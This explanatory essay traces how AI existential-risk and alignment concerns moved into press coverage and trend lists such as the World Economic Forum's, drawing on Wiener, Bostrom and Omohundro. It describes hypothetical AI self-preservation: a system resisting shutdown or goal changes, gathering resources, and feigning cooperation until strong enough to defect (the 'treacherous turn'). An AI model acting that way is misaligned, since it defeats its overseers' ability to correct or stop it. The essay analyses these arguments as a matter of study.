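# How AI alignment and existential risk entered mainstream technology-trend writing

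## What is technology-trend writing, and what was the original concern?

Technology-trend writing is commentary for a general or business audience on which technologies will soon matter. It includes consultants' yearly lists of trends, the World Economic Forum's rankings of global risks, research groups' annual reviews of artificial intelligence (AI), and popular books and numbered lists about the future. From about 2014, as famous scientists and businessmen began to issue public warnings, it started to cover a worry previously confined to a small circle of researchers that people might build an AI system more capable than themselves and then lose the ability to correct or stop it.

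Researchers call the technical side of that worry alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. At first they discussed it mainly for systems more capable than people, because a failure in such a system might pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Trend writers usually put the worry next to harms that AI already causes or soon may, such as bias, breaches of privacy and lost jobs. People have made three claims about the effect of discussing them together: it made the worry look smaller, it made the worry respectable, and it changed what readers took "alignment" to mean.

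### Who writes about trends, and how they choose

Gartner, a business and technology research firm, sells advice to companies and government offices that buy computer systems. Each autumn it names ten "top strategic technology trends". Gartner (2025) presented the 2026 list at the firm's own conference. The list is for chief information officers and other heads of IT, who are meant to use the trends to "protect enterprise value". Gartner chose ten trends with the potential to drive innovation, strengthen resilience and increase trust, on horizons of one to three or three to five years. All ten are things a company can buy, build or do. A danger appears on such a list only as a product or a task, such as "AI security platforms" in the 2026 list, or the controls for "increasingly autonomous digital workers" that Gartner's *FAQs* (2026) place under one of the themes for 2027.

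The World Economic Forum, which holds the yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos, bases its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) on a survey of more than 1,300 experts from universities, business, government, international organisations and civil society. They assess 33 risks selected by the Forum and may nominate others. An event qualifies as a global risk if it would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. Respondents rate the severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten, and the Forum takes a simple average. Someone who fears a deep recession and someone who fears extinction can both give the maximum score of 7. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the two-year period and fifth for the ten-year period, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*.

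Annual AI reports, such as Stanford University's AI Index and the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report, collect a year's research results, investments and laws for people who work in AI, fund it or regulate it. Their editors choose the chapters, and topics with new figures every year are easier to include.

In popular books on the future, a single author argues a thesis to general readers. Such a book can also make its author a source for journalists. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) traced the subject through British newspapers from 2007 and repeatedly found people who had written such books, including the astronomer Martin Rees (*Our Final Century*, 2003), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (*The Singularity Is Near*, 2005) and the philosopher Toby Ord (*The Precipice*, 2020). Media lists are the lightest form. An editor or freelance writer picks a round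 number of items that a hurried reader will recognise, and each has to fit into about a paragraph.

### Why a list can shape what it describes

Sociologists of expectations study how predictions about technology affect its development. The Expectations Network's *About the network* describes a group of scholars, formed in 2002, who regard expectations as decisive for how new fields fare. Their standard example is Moore's law, the 1960s forecast that microchips would keep growing more powerful at a steady exponential rate. Chip makers believed the forecast and based their plans and spending on it, which gave their competitors a reason to do the same.

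In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) find the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy too simple, since it suggests that any vision will come true if enough trusted people repeat it. They studied Gartner to learn why some predictions have more influence than others. They call it a "promissory organisation", an intermediary that routinely produces claims about the future and so helps shape the market it describes.

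One of the two spent almost a year watching an English council choose software for managing its customer relations. The favourite was a young firm that nobody at the council had heard of, so an IT manager rang Gartner. Gartner's analysts in Britain and America had not heard of it either, and one of them wrote that the proposal was not necessarily in the council's best interests. The vendor protested that Gartner had no category for what it sold. A second analyst met the vendor, was impressed, and advised the council not to read too much into the firm's obscurity, but the council dropped the vendor anyway.

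At a conference, the same researchers saw a Gartner analyst show his old predictions to more than 200 people. In 1996 he had forecast that distance learning would be mainstream on 80 percent of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, few people raised their hands, and the audience took it in good humour. A third case was the Magic Quadrant, Gartner's chart rating software vendors on "completeness of vision" and "ability to execute". Vendors complained of bias, but Gartner defended the rankings through a review process that could involve 16 or 17 people. The chart's criteria changed how buyers thought about buying software.

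So categories last, rankings are influential but contested, and bold forecasts are soon forgotten, with few consequences for the forecaster. If that applies to AI, a regular entry under a fixed name in a yearly list probably does more to establish a concern than a dramatic prediction in one edition. It may not apply fully, because Pollock and Williams studied software purchasing, and a council rejecting a supplier is very different from a government deciding which dangers to prepare for. They also point out that nobody can hold forecasters to account for predictions set far enough in the future, as most forecasts of AI catastrophe used to be.

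Most of this research is about hopeful promises. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, extends it to the mass media and asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well there.

### The argument that the lists inherited

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in the journal *Science*, already contains much of the argument. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, set out to refute the belief that a machine must stay under its makers' control because they made it. He pointed to draughts programs that could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Burden (2023) describes most thinking on the problem before the turn of the millennium as extremely speculative, and Wiener also reasoned largely from examples and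 fables.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). His 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. According to the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the book's thesis is that a rapid rise to superintelligence is a serious possibility and that, if it happens, the extinction of human civilisation is a plausible default outcome.

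The reasoning starts from a minimal definition of intelligence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that it makes no difference how engineers build it. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that ability and goals are largely independent, so a system could be brilliant and, without any malice, aim only to make paperclips.

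Somebody then has to state the machine's goal, and will probably state it badly. Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production months earlier. A graver example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war by playing war games, and wins on points at the cost of national survival. He compared such machines to genies in folk tales, who grant a wish exactly as worded, and warned that the purpose put into the machine should be one that "we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

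Bostrom makes the same point with a system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a passage reprinted by Manchester University in Indiana, the system is weak at first and pleases the sponsor in the expected ways, by answering questions and making money. Once it is clever enough, it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* explains as an AI doing what you ask in an unforeseen and destructive way.

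When an ordinary machine goes wrong, its owners can switch it off and try again. Wiener and Omohundro gave different reasons why this remedy would fail with intelligent machines. Wiener warned that a machine may act so fast that people do not learn in time that they ought to stop it, even if it does not resist. Omohundro argued that it would resist. A chess robot cannot play chess once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the standard of its goal, and the robot will act to prevent it. A system also has a reason to block changes to its goal, because it can predict that a later version of itself with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. It has a reason to gather resources too, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble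 with the idea, while people at some of his older lectures had stood up, red in the face, and screamed.

The last step is that the harm grows with capability. Bostrom thought experience would teach people the reverse, because driverless cars and military robots would have fewer accidents as they improved, and people would conclude that smarter AI is safer. That is true while a system is too weak to get its way, since it does best by cooperating and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to win, it no longer needs to cooperate. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn", and it most sharply separates this worry from concerns about bias or lost jobs. An investigator can count unfair decisions, but on this argument years of good behaviour are compatible with the disaster. A sceptic can fairly complain that this makes the argument very hard to refute from experience.

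The people who made this argument stated some of its conditions. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom wrote that the reasoning about protecting a goal applies to a system with a definite top goal, but need not apply to human beings, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. Omohundro allowed for three unusual cases in which a system might rewrite its own goals. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the AI that people actually build pursues a single goal. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", rather than to halt development, because it could help against other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

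A forerunner appeared in *Wired* magazine in the spring of 2000. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology and saw self-replication as their common danger. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, and Markoff (2000) reported the essay as a break with the industry's usual optimism.

### Framing, and how to test the three claims

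An argument this long does not fit into one item of a list, so a writer has to select from it, which communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient in a text, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The safe option was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as saving 200, but by 22 percent when the same option was described as leaving 400 to die.

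If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, one writer might present it as a faulty product that a company rushed to market, and call for regulation. Another might present it as a small sign that nobody knows how to give a machine the right goal, and call for research. Both can be accurate. Entman stresses that what a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, but also that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on readers. That second point sets the standard of proof for all three claims. A count of what trend reports print is evidence about the reports, but any claim about their readers needs evidence from those readers.

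Dilution means that the concern loses attention or seems less serious because it appears among other issues. The best evidence would be an experiment in which some people read about the risk alone, others read about it next to bias and jobs, and the second group ends up less worried. Surveys that repeat the same question over years would be weaker evidence, because much else changes in that time. A shrinking share of column space is weak evidence by itself, because the total may be growing. Rankings also need care, because the Forum ranks the same risk very differently over its two time horizons. If people who hear about several harms worry about extinction as much as before, or more, that is evidence against dilution.

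Legitimation is the process by which a fringe concern becomes one that respectable people and institutions may voice. Views outside what Entman calls "the bounds of acceptable discourse" rarely influence policy. For AI risk, early reactions provide a baseline for comparison. Omohundro faced screaming audiences, and when Cambridge academics set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, Nerlich recalls that some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. Evidence of legitimation would be officials, executives and established scientists stating the concern under their own names without being ridiculed. To credit mainstream coverage with the change, one would also have to show that the coverage came first and that people were not simply reacting to better AI.

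A change in the meaning of "alignment" would show up in definitions and examples. If writers once illustrated it with a machine that resists being switched off, and later with a chatbot that declines to be rude, the meaning has changed even if the definition has stayed the same. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, notes that a frame has great power once a common term conveys it, because anyone who uses a different term risks sounding confused. Such a change is harder to test for in readers than in texts, since many readers had no earlier meaning to lose. When Nerlich began her survey of the press in 2023, she had heard of alignment only in connection with car tyres. For a reader like her, the question is which meaning of AI alignment she encountered first.

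## How did the concern reach the general press?

Between May 2014 and January 2015, a physicist, two billionaires and a small research institute made the statements about AI that newspapers quoted for years. The film *Transcendence* was the occasion for the first. While it was in cinemas, four scientists warned in The Independent on 1 May 2014 that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake in history". The headline of their article, *Stephen Hawking* (2014), named only the most famous of them. The others were the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had co-written a standard textbook on AI.

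The four wrote that self-driving cars and digital assistants such as Siri would probably look minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. They argued that no law of physics prevents people from arranging particles into something that computes better than a brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could then repeatedly improve its own design, until it could outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that nobody understands. In the short term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, but in the long term it "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They thought the world was treating AI more or less as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had simply replied that they would leave the lights on. They named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing serious research on the risk.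 Three of the four writers had an interest in the matter, since Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of one of these institutes, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (University of Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy, 2014).

The authors explained how a machine might become powerful, but left out the step of the older argument that explains why a powerful machine would do harm. They mentioned neither Wiener's badly worded wish nor Omohundro's chess robot that resists being switched off. Readers had to supply the machine's motive themselves, and could take one from films.

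The scientists also raised the worry alongside others from the start. They discussed autonomous weapons first, as a near-term danger, then economic dislocation, and finally loss of control. Trend writers who later listed the three together were using a grouping that worried scientists had already made.

Other writers soon added their own imagery when they discussed the essay. Even before The Independent printed it, Wei had quoted an earlier version in a blog post titled *We should take Skynet seriously*, after the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Kurzweil Library's *Are we taking AI seriously enough?* (2014) paired a fair summary with a photograph of a Reaper combat drone. By October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* described the essay as having set off arguments about whether robots would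 enslave people, although the essay mentions neither robots nor slavery.

### A difficult book becomes a bestseller

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the same year. *The New Yorker*'s 2015 profile of him, *The Doomsday Invention*, called the book "a dense meditation" and remarked on how odd it was that it had reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. A famous reader probably helped. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter on 2 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

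Many people learned of the book second-hand. *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a 2014 post on the discussion site MetaFilter, introduced it through *Terminator* and *The Matrix* as a source of "detailed arguments in support of your fears of Skynet". It also linked to an extract in the online magazine Slate, titled *You Should Be Terrified of Superintelligent Machines*. The extract dealt with how intelligence relates to goals, so readers who were not put off by the title could follow the link to find the missing step in the argument.

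Sceptics mostly replied that the machines in question did not exist yet. The commentator in WGBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) objected that nobody had made anything as intelligent as an amoeba, and called the prospect of runaway machine intelligence a fantasy presented as fact. This is a reasonable objection to anyone who thought such machines were close, but it has less force against Bostrom, who did not think so.

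Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to correct two misunderstandings in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but they wanted safety work to start early because they thought the problem would take several decades to solve. They feared that a machine would wipe out humanity as a side effect of using all available resources for some other goal, not that it would "wake up" and turn on people out of malice. Muehlhauser quoted Russell's remark that an AI's goals might not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race".

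By December 2014, a business audience could read nearly the whole argument on the website of the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meeting. Muehlhauser included figures that did not help his case. In a survey of the most cited living AI scientists, respondents gave an average probability of 8 percent to an existential catastrophe from human-level AI and 40 percent to an outcome that was good on balance. The Forum ran a photograph of a humanoid robot's hand working a switchboard above the article.

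### Musk, Hawking and Gates

On 24 October 2014, Musk took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) aeronautics conference. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he told an audience member that if he "were to guess" at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was "probably" artificial intelligence. He was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be some regulatory oversight to make sure that people did not do something very foolish.

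Musk hedged three times in two sentences, and reporters dropped the hedges. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote that Musk had issued his warning "in no uncertain terms". Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI* recast the purpose of the oversight as stopping machines from enslaving humanity. Musk had invited some of this by choosing the demon image himself and adding that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" by comparison. He did not say what would make the demon hard to control.

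Hawking's best-known sentence about AI came when the BBC asked him about his new speech system, which Intel had built with the help of a company whose program learned which words he was likely to want next. He said that the primitive forms of AI so far had proved very useful. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, published on 2 December 2014, then quoted his warning that "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human ..." He said that such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. For a contrasting view, the article quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who believed that people would stay in charge "for a decently long time".

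The day after Hawking's remarks, AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared his scenario to the *Terminator* movies, and City AM's *Stephen Hawking* opened by saying he had warned of a "robot revolution". Both reports quoted his key sentence correctly and kept his conclusion, and AFP also included the step in his argument about self-improvement. But the comparison suggested a war between people and hostile machines. Hawking had described a contest that people lose because they are slower, and he had mentioned neither robots nor films.

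Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also voiced concern on 28 January 2015, while answering questions from users of the discussion site Reddit. One asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reports his answer. Gates said machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well", but a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said he agreed with Musk.

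The New Daily's *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015) changed Bill Gates's phrase "super intelligence" to "super robots", although it quoted him correctly a few lines later. TechRadar's *Scared of robots* joked that Asimo, Honda's walking robot, was "going to get you". When Gates repeated his view on Reddit in March 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported it for the World Economic Forum under a headline in which Gates agreed with both Musk and Hawking.

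By then there had been several warnings, and each new one gave reporters a reason to repeat the earlier ones. The warnings were not very independent, since Musk had recommended Bostrom's book and Gates was endorsing Musk, but a reader could easily take them for separate expert findings.

### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute released a more cautious document, an open letter, on 11 January 2015, between Hawking's interview and Gates's answer. The institute, a volunteer organisation that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others had set up in 2014, had held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. The letter's signers that day included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. On 15 January Musk gave $10 million for research grants,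 as the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is mild. The signers observed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its potential benefits were huge. They recommended "expanded research" on making AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or robots. The attached research priorities covered law, ethics and economics as well as computer science. An AI institute at the University of Georgia called the letter "rather modest" in its *Newsletter 2015* (2015).

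The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, nearly reversed the letter's message. The signers had pledged nothing, and they wanted more research. The article reported the letter's content fairly, including the line about doing what people want, and mentioned research on lost jobs as well as safeguards for AI that runs infrastructure. But the BBC put the cross-heading "Rampant AI" above this account and repeated Hawking's December remark to add the danger that the letter had left out.

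*Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), a report for the technology site CNET, opened by saying that a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" was decades away. Muehlhauser had specifically said that nobody should expect a sociopath.

ITPro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* made a smaller change that did more damage to the argument. It replaced "want" with "tell", so the signers' goal became robots that "do just what we tell them to". Wiener's genie is dangerous because it does just that. The writer very likely thought the two phrases meant the same, as most readers would.

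Some coverage was sober. The news agency AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) described a call for attention to safety and ethics without mentioning slaves or demons, though it too was illustrated with a humanoid robot. These reports are a selection and don't show how the press as a whole covered the subject. The inaccurate ones made similar errors. Reporters kept the claim that machines might escape control, and often the idea that they would improve themselves, but they portrayed robots with bad intentions and seldom mentioned the badly specified goal, the absence of malice or the long time horizon.

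A separate open letter on killer robots followed in late July 2015. At an AI conference in Buenos Aires, more than 1,000 researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, according to The Conversation's *Open letter*. They feared a global arms race, which could happen even if the weapons had no goals of their own and worked exactly as their owners intended.

Musk and Hawking signed both the January 2015 letter and the later weapons letter, the Future of Life Institute published both, and journalists used the same words for both. WBUR's programme *Killer Robots Could Destroy Humanity (So Let's Stop That From Happening, OK?)* (2015) was about the weapons ban. In the headline of *Musk, Hawking*, The Christian Science Monitor urged readers to terminate killer robots "before they terminate us". Academics could lose track of the letters too. In her survey of the British press, Nerlich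 begins 2015 with the weapons letter and leaves out the January one.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who directed research at Microsoft, collected every article that the *New York Times* had published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million in all. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

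Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled each paragraph for 15 cents apiece. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, both on five-point scales, and used a fixed list to mark any hopes and fears it expressed. The hopes included better health care and easier work, and the fears included lost jobs, military uses, machines without ethics and loss of control.

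Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009, several years before Hawking and Musk spoke up. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the three decades, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. As coverage grew, the share of AI articles that voiced a fear of losing control rose to more than three times its 1980s level. Worries about jobs and ethics grew too. "Doomsday" is among the keywords most typical of AI articles in 2010–2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "empathy".

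The tripling is based on little data. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could noticeably change the share in any one year. They also counted a paragraph if just one of three workers had marked it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, it included every genuine case that any worker had spotted, but about one in five of the cases it included was false. Requiring two votes removed the false cases but also 41 percent of the genuine ones. Nobody ran the same test on loss of control, a vaguer category that might well produce more errors.

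The definition also limits what the study can show. The workers' category was "Humans lose control of powerful AI systems", with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples, so it would include a joke about *The Terminator* as easily as a summary of Bostrom. The study is therefore decent evidence that the *Times* wrote more often about machines escaping control, but not evidence of how much of the argument reached its readers.

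To study the public as well as one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it over Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. In a sample of 100 posts the program flagged, about 80 percent did express the fear, and the trend on Reddit followed the newspaper's. This partly supports the finding, but Reddit users are not the general public, and the program had learned the category from the same generous labels.

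Fast and Horvitz could not say what caused the 2009 rise, but they note that it followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. A *Times* article that year described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel behind the meeting, so some of the coverage he counted resulted from his own work.

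### Were the people sounding the alarm outsiders?

In the best-known sociological account, *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) follows the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 and argues that "expanding experts" played the leading role in shaping the view of AI as an existential threat. He uses the term for people with undeniable standing in one field who speak with its authority about another. Hawking knew about black holes and Musk about rockets and cars, but Galanos considers their knowledge of AI questionable. He also traces the impact of such statements on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, finds AI experts largely absent from the debate, and recommends bringing them into policymaking.

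*Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) includes interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, most of them conducted when the warnings were still recent. The specialists complained that hype could harm their research by leading people to expect or fear more than it could deliver. Many also admitted exaggerating a little when they needed money from investors.

Galanos's thesis accurately describes whom the press chose to quote. The Independent named only Hawking in its headline, although Russell was the AI specialist among the authors. The BBC's report on the open letter began with "scientists including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk", although Musk was not a scientist and neither man worked on AI. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* nearly stated the thesis outright: when such a pioneer worries, "the world listens". The effect lasted,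 and when the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights later took evidence on AI, its chair still invoked "the late Stephen Hawking" in the opening remarks.

The worry came partly from within the AI field. The open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), printed in the magazine of the main American AI association, listed ten authors, all of whom did AI research or had founded AI companies. They included the association's president and the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading researchers on neural networks, also signed the letter. The Slate Star Codex blog post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* named others, among them David McAllester, whose work had influenced the chess computer Deep Blue and who thought machines would inevitably design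 better versions of themselves.

The signatures showed that many AI researchers thought safety research worthwhile, which is much less than Musk was telling reporters. The letter was mild enough for people who did not fear extinction to sign. Horvitz signed it, and in the same month, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*, said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks. Another signer, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, was one of the most persistent critics of the worry about extinction.

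Galanos's claim about policy is also somewhat too strong. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence did question Bostrom, but its *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* places him in a joint session with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, and lists other specialists. A quotation from Hawking in a policy paper is evidence that an official had heard of him. It is harder to show influence, because that requires finding a decision that officials would not otherwise have made.

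Most likely, AI researchers and philosophers developed the worry, some of them recruited famous allies, and editors then put those allies in the headlines. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos still presents Hawking and Musk as the popularisers of doomsday scenarios. But he also has to account for Hinton, an AI insider who had by then become a prominent voice on the same side, and here he turns to rivalries among schools of AI research.

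### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

AI researchers debated the concern in *MIT Technology Review* in the autumn of 2016. Etzioni had been writing against the fear since at least December 2014, when he published an essay arguing that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. A commenter in the forum thread *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us* pointed out that Etzioni had co-written an early and widely read paper on AI safety in 1994.

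On 20 September 2016 Etzioni presented a survey, which AI Impacts describes in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The American AI association had put one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for long and significant work in the field, and 80 replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and said that more than nine in ten of the experts considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. He concluded that few of them saw AI as a threat to humanity.

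Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had filled in the survey himself, chosen "more than 25 years", and been counted among the unworried. By that reasoning, they wrote, people should also ignore climate change. They added that the same numbers would have supported the headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Bostrom had asked about the threat in his survey of the most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

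They were plainly right about the survey, because a predicted date doesn't show whether the respondent thinks AI is dangerous. Their own figure also needs care, because it combines "on balance bad" with "existential catastrophe". The average probability for existential catastrophe alone was 8 percent, as Muehlhauser had reported. A writer could therefore have quoted Bostrom's respondents accurately either to reassure the public or to alarm it.

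Dafoe and Russell also restated the step in the argument that the newspapers had left out. Crediting Wiener, they explained that the risk comes from releasing an optimising process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, when those people may be unable to undo the result. The risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness", despite what the media suggested.

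Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he still disagreed on many details. But he agreed that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He said this had been a major concern of his, which a White House report on AI had since partly eased.

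## How did it become one item in lists of AI problems?

In October 2016, while Etzioni and his critics were still arguing about his survey, the World Economic Forum published *Top 9 ethical issues in artificial intelligence* (2016) on its website. The list begins with unemployment, inequality and the effect of chatbots on human behaviour, followed by machine mistakes, "racist robots" and security. Items seven and eight, "evil genies" and how to control a machine cleverer than people, briefly give general readers most of Bostrom's argument. Item nine is the rights of robots.

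The genie item is a short version of Wiener's fable. Someone asks an AI system to eradicate cancer, and after a lot of computing it produces a formula that works by killing everyone. The writer adds that the machine is unlikely to turn evil as it would in a Hollywood film. Item eight compares people with other animals. Humans dominate bigger and stronger animals because they are clever enough to cage and train them, so a cleverer machine might one day have the same advantage over humans. People could not count on pulling the plug, because the machine might expect that and defend itself.

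The list's account is more accurate than most newspaper reports of 2014 and 2015 because it includes the badly specified goal and the absence of malice, which reporters usually left out.

Its writer was familiar with such ideas. The author's World Economic Forum profile mentions a master's degree in neuroscience and psychology, a programme at Singularity University and a vice-presidency at the Foresight Institute, a think tank for "world-changing future technologies". Since an enthusiast for future technology condensed the argument, anything missing was probably left out because of the format rather than because the writer didn't understand the concern.

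### What the format did to the argument

A numbered list gives every item the same kind of heading, however serious the problem. The length of the nine items also has little to do with severity. Chatbots and addictive games take up about 260 words, jobs about 230, and the rights of robots about 200, including the question of whether deleting failed programs could amount to mass murder. The death of everyone on the planet gets about 150 words and the loss of control about 130. Together, these two items make up about a fifth of the text, a larger share than they typically get in later lists.

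The word "ethical" in the title probably matters more than the word counts. A caption under the lead photograph raises the question of what moral framework should guide people. That question suits inequality, because people disagree about what a fair distribution would be, but it doesn't suit the genie example. Everyone already agrees that a cure for cancer should not kill the patients, and the person who made the wish meant well but had no way to state the goal so that the machine could not find a disastrous way of meeting it. By Entman's definition, a frame also suggests a remedy. "Ethical" suggests principles and good conduct, whereas the argument is for engineering research. The writer very likely used the word loosely, as many people do, for any question about what to do with a new technology.

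The 2016 list gives no probabilities or dates, so someone who reads only the list can't tell how likely the genie is compared with mass unemployment. Less than two years earlier, Muehlhauser had given both in an article on the same World Economic Forum website, and he had been open about how little anyone knew. He wrote that research on AI risk might resemble early research on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a problem that turned out to be easier to solve than pessimists feared. Or it might resemble climate science around 1975, when a few scientists had gathered an initial case but there was no consensus. He did not know which comparison was right, and he conceded that his points did not by themselves establish a serious threat.

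The argument suffers most from the gap between items seven and eight. The genie item opens with a link back to security ("It's not just adversaries we have to worry about"), but nothing connects it to the item on control. Someone who reads only about the genie can reply that people would check the formula before using it, or switch the computer off, while someone who reads only about control can ask why a machine would resist people at all. Each item answers the objection to the other, because a machine with a badly worded goal can do harm without malice, and if it is cleverer than its owners, it may not let them correct the wording. Bostrom and Omohundro had set out these steps in sequence for that reason, but as separate items they look like two exotic worries that are easy to answer.

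Another part of the argument appears separately, in item four, on "artificial stupidity". The writer explains that engineers train a system on examples, that the examples can't cover everything it will meet in the real world, and that random patterns of dots can make it see things that aren't there. This is a good reason to expect that a machine will sometimes misread a wish, but the writer discusses it only as a source of mistakes in present-day systems and does not return to it.

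The list was easy to reprint. The Forum published a French version, and its licence allows anyone to republish its articles non-commercially, with credit and without changes. A copy that followed the licence therefore kept all nine items in their original order. It also carried the Forum's name, which influences most readers more than the small print attributing the views to the author alone.

### The same grouping in other hands

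Extinction had appeared in one of the World Economic Forum's lists a year before, without explanation. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports a survey in which 816 executives and experts, mostly from the information technology industry, estimated when each of 21 technologies would reach a "tipping point". For AI in decision-making, the tipping point was the first AI machine on a company's board of directors. The average estimate was 2026, excluding respondents who answered "never". Forty-five percent expected it by 2025, the lowest share for any of the 21 technologies.

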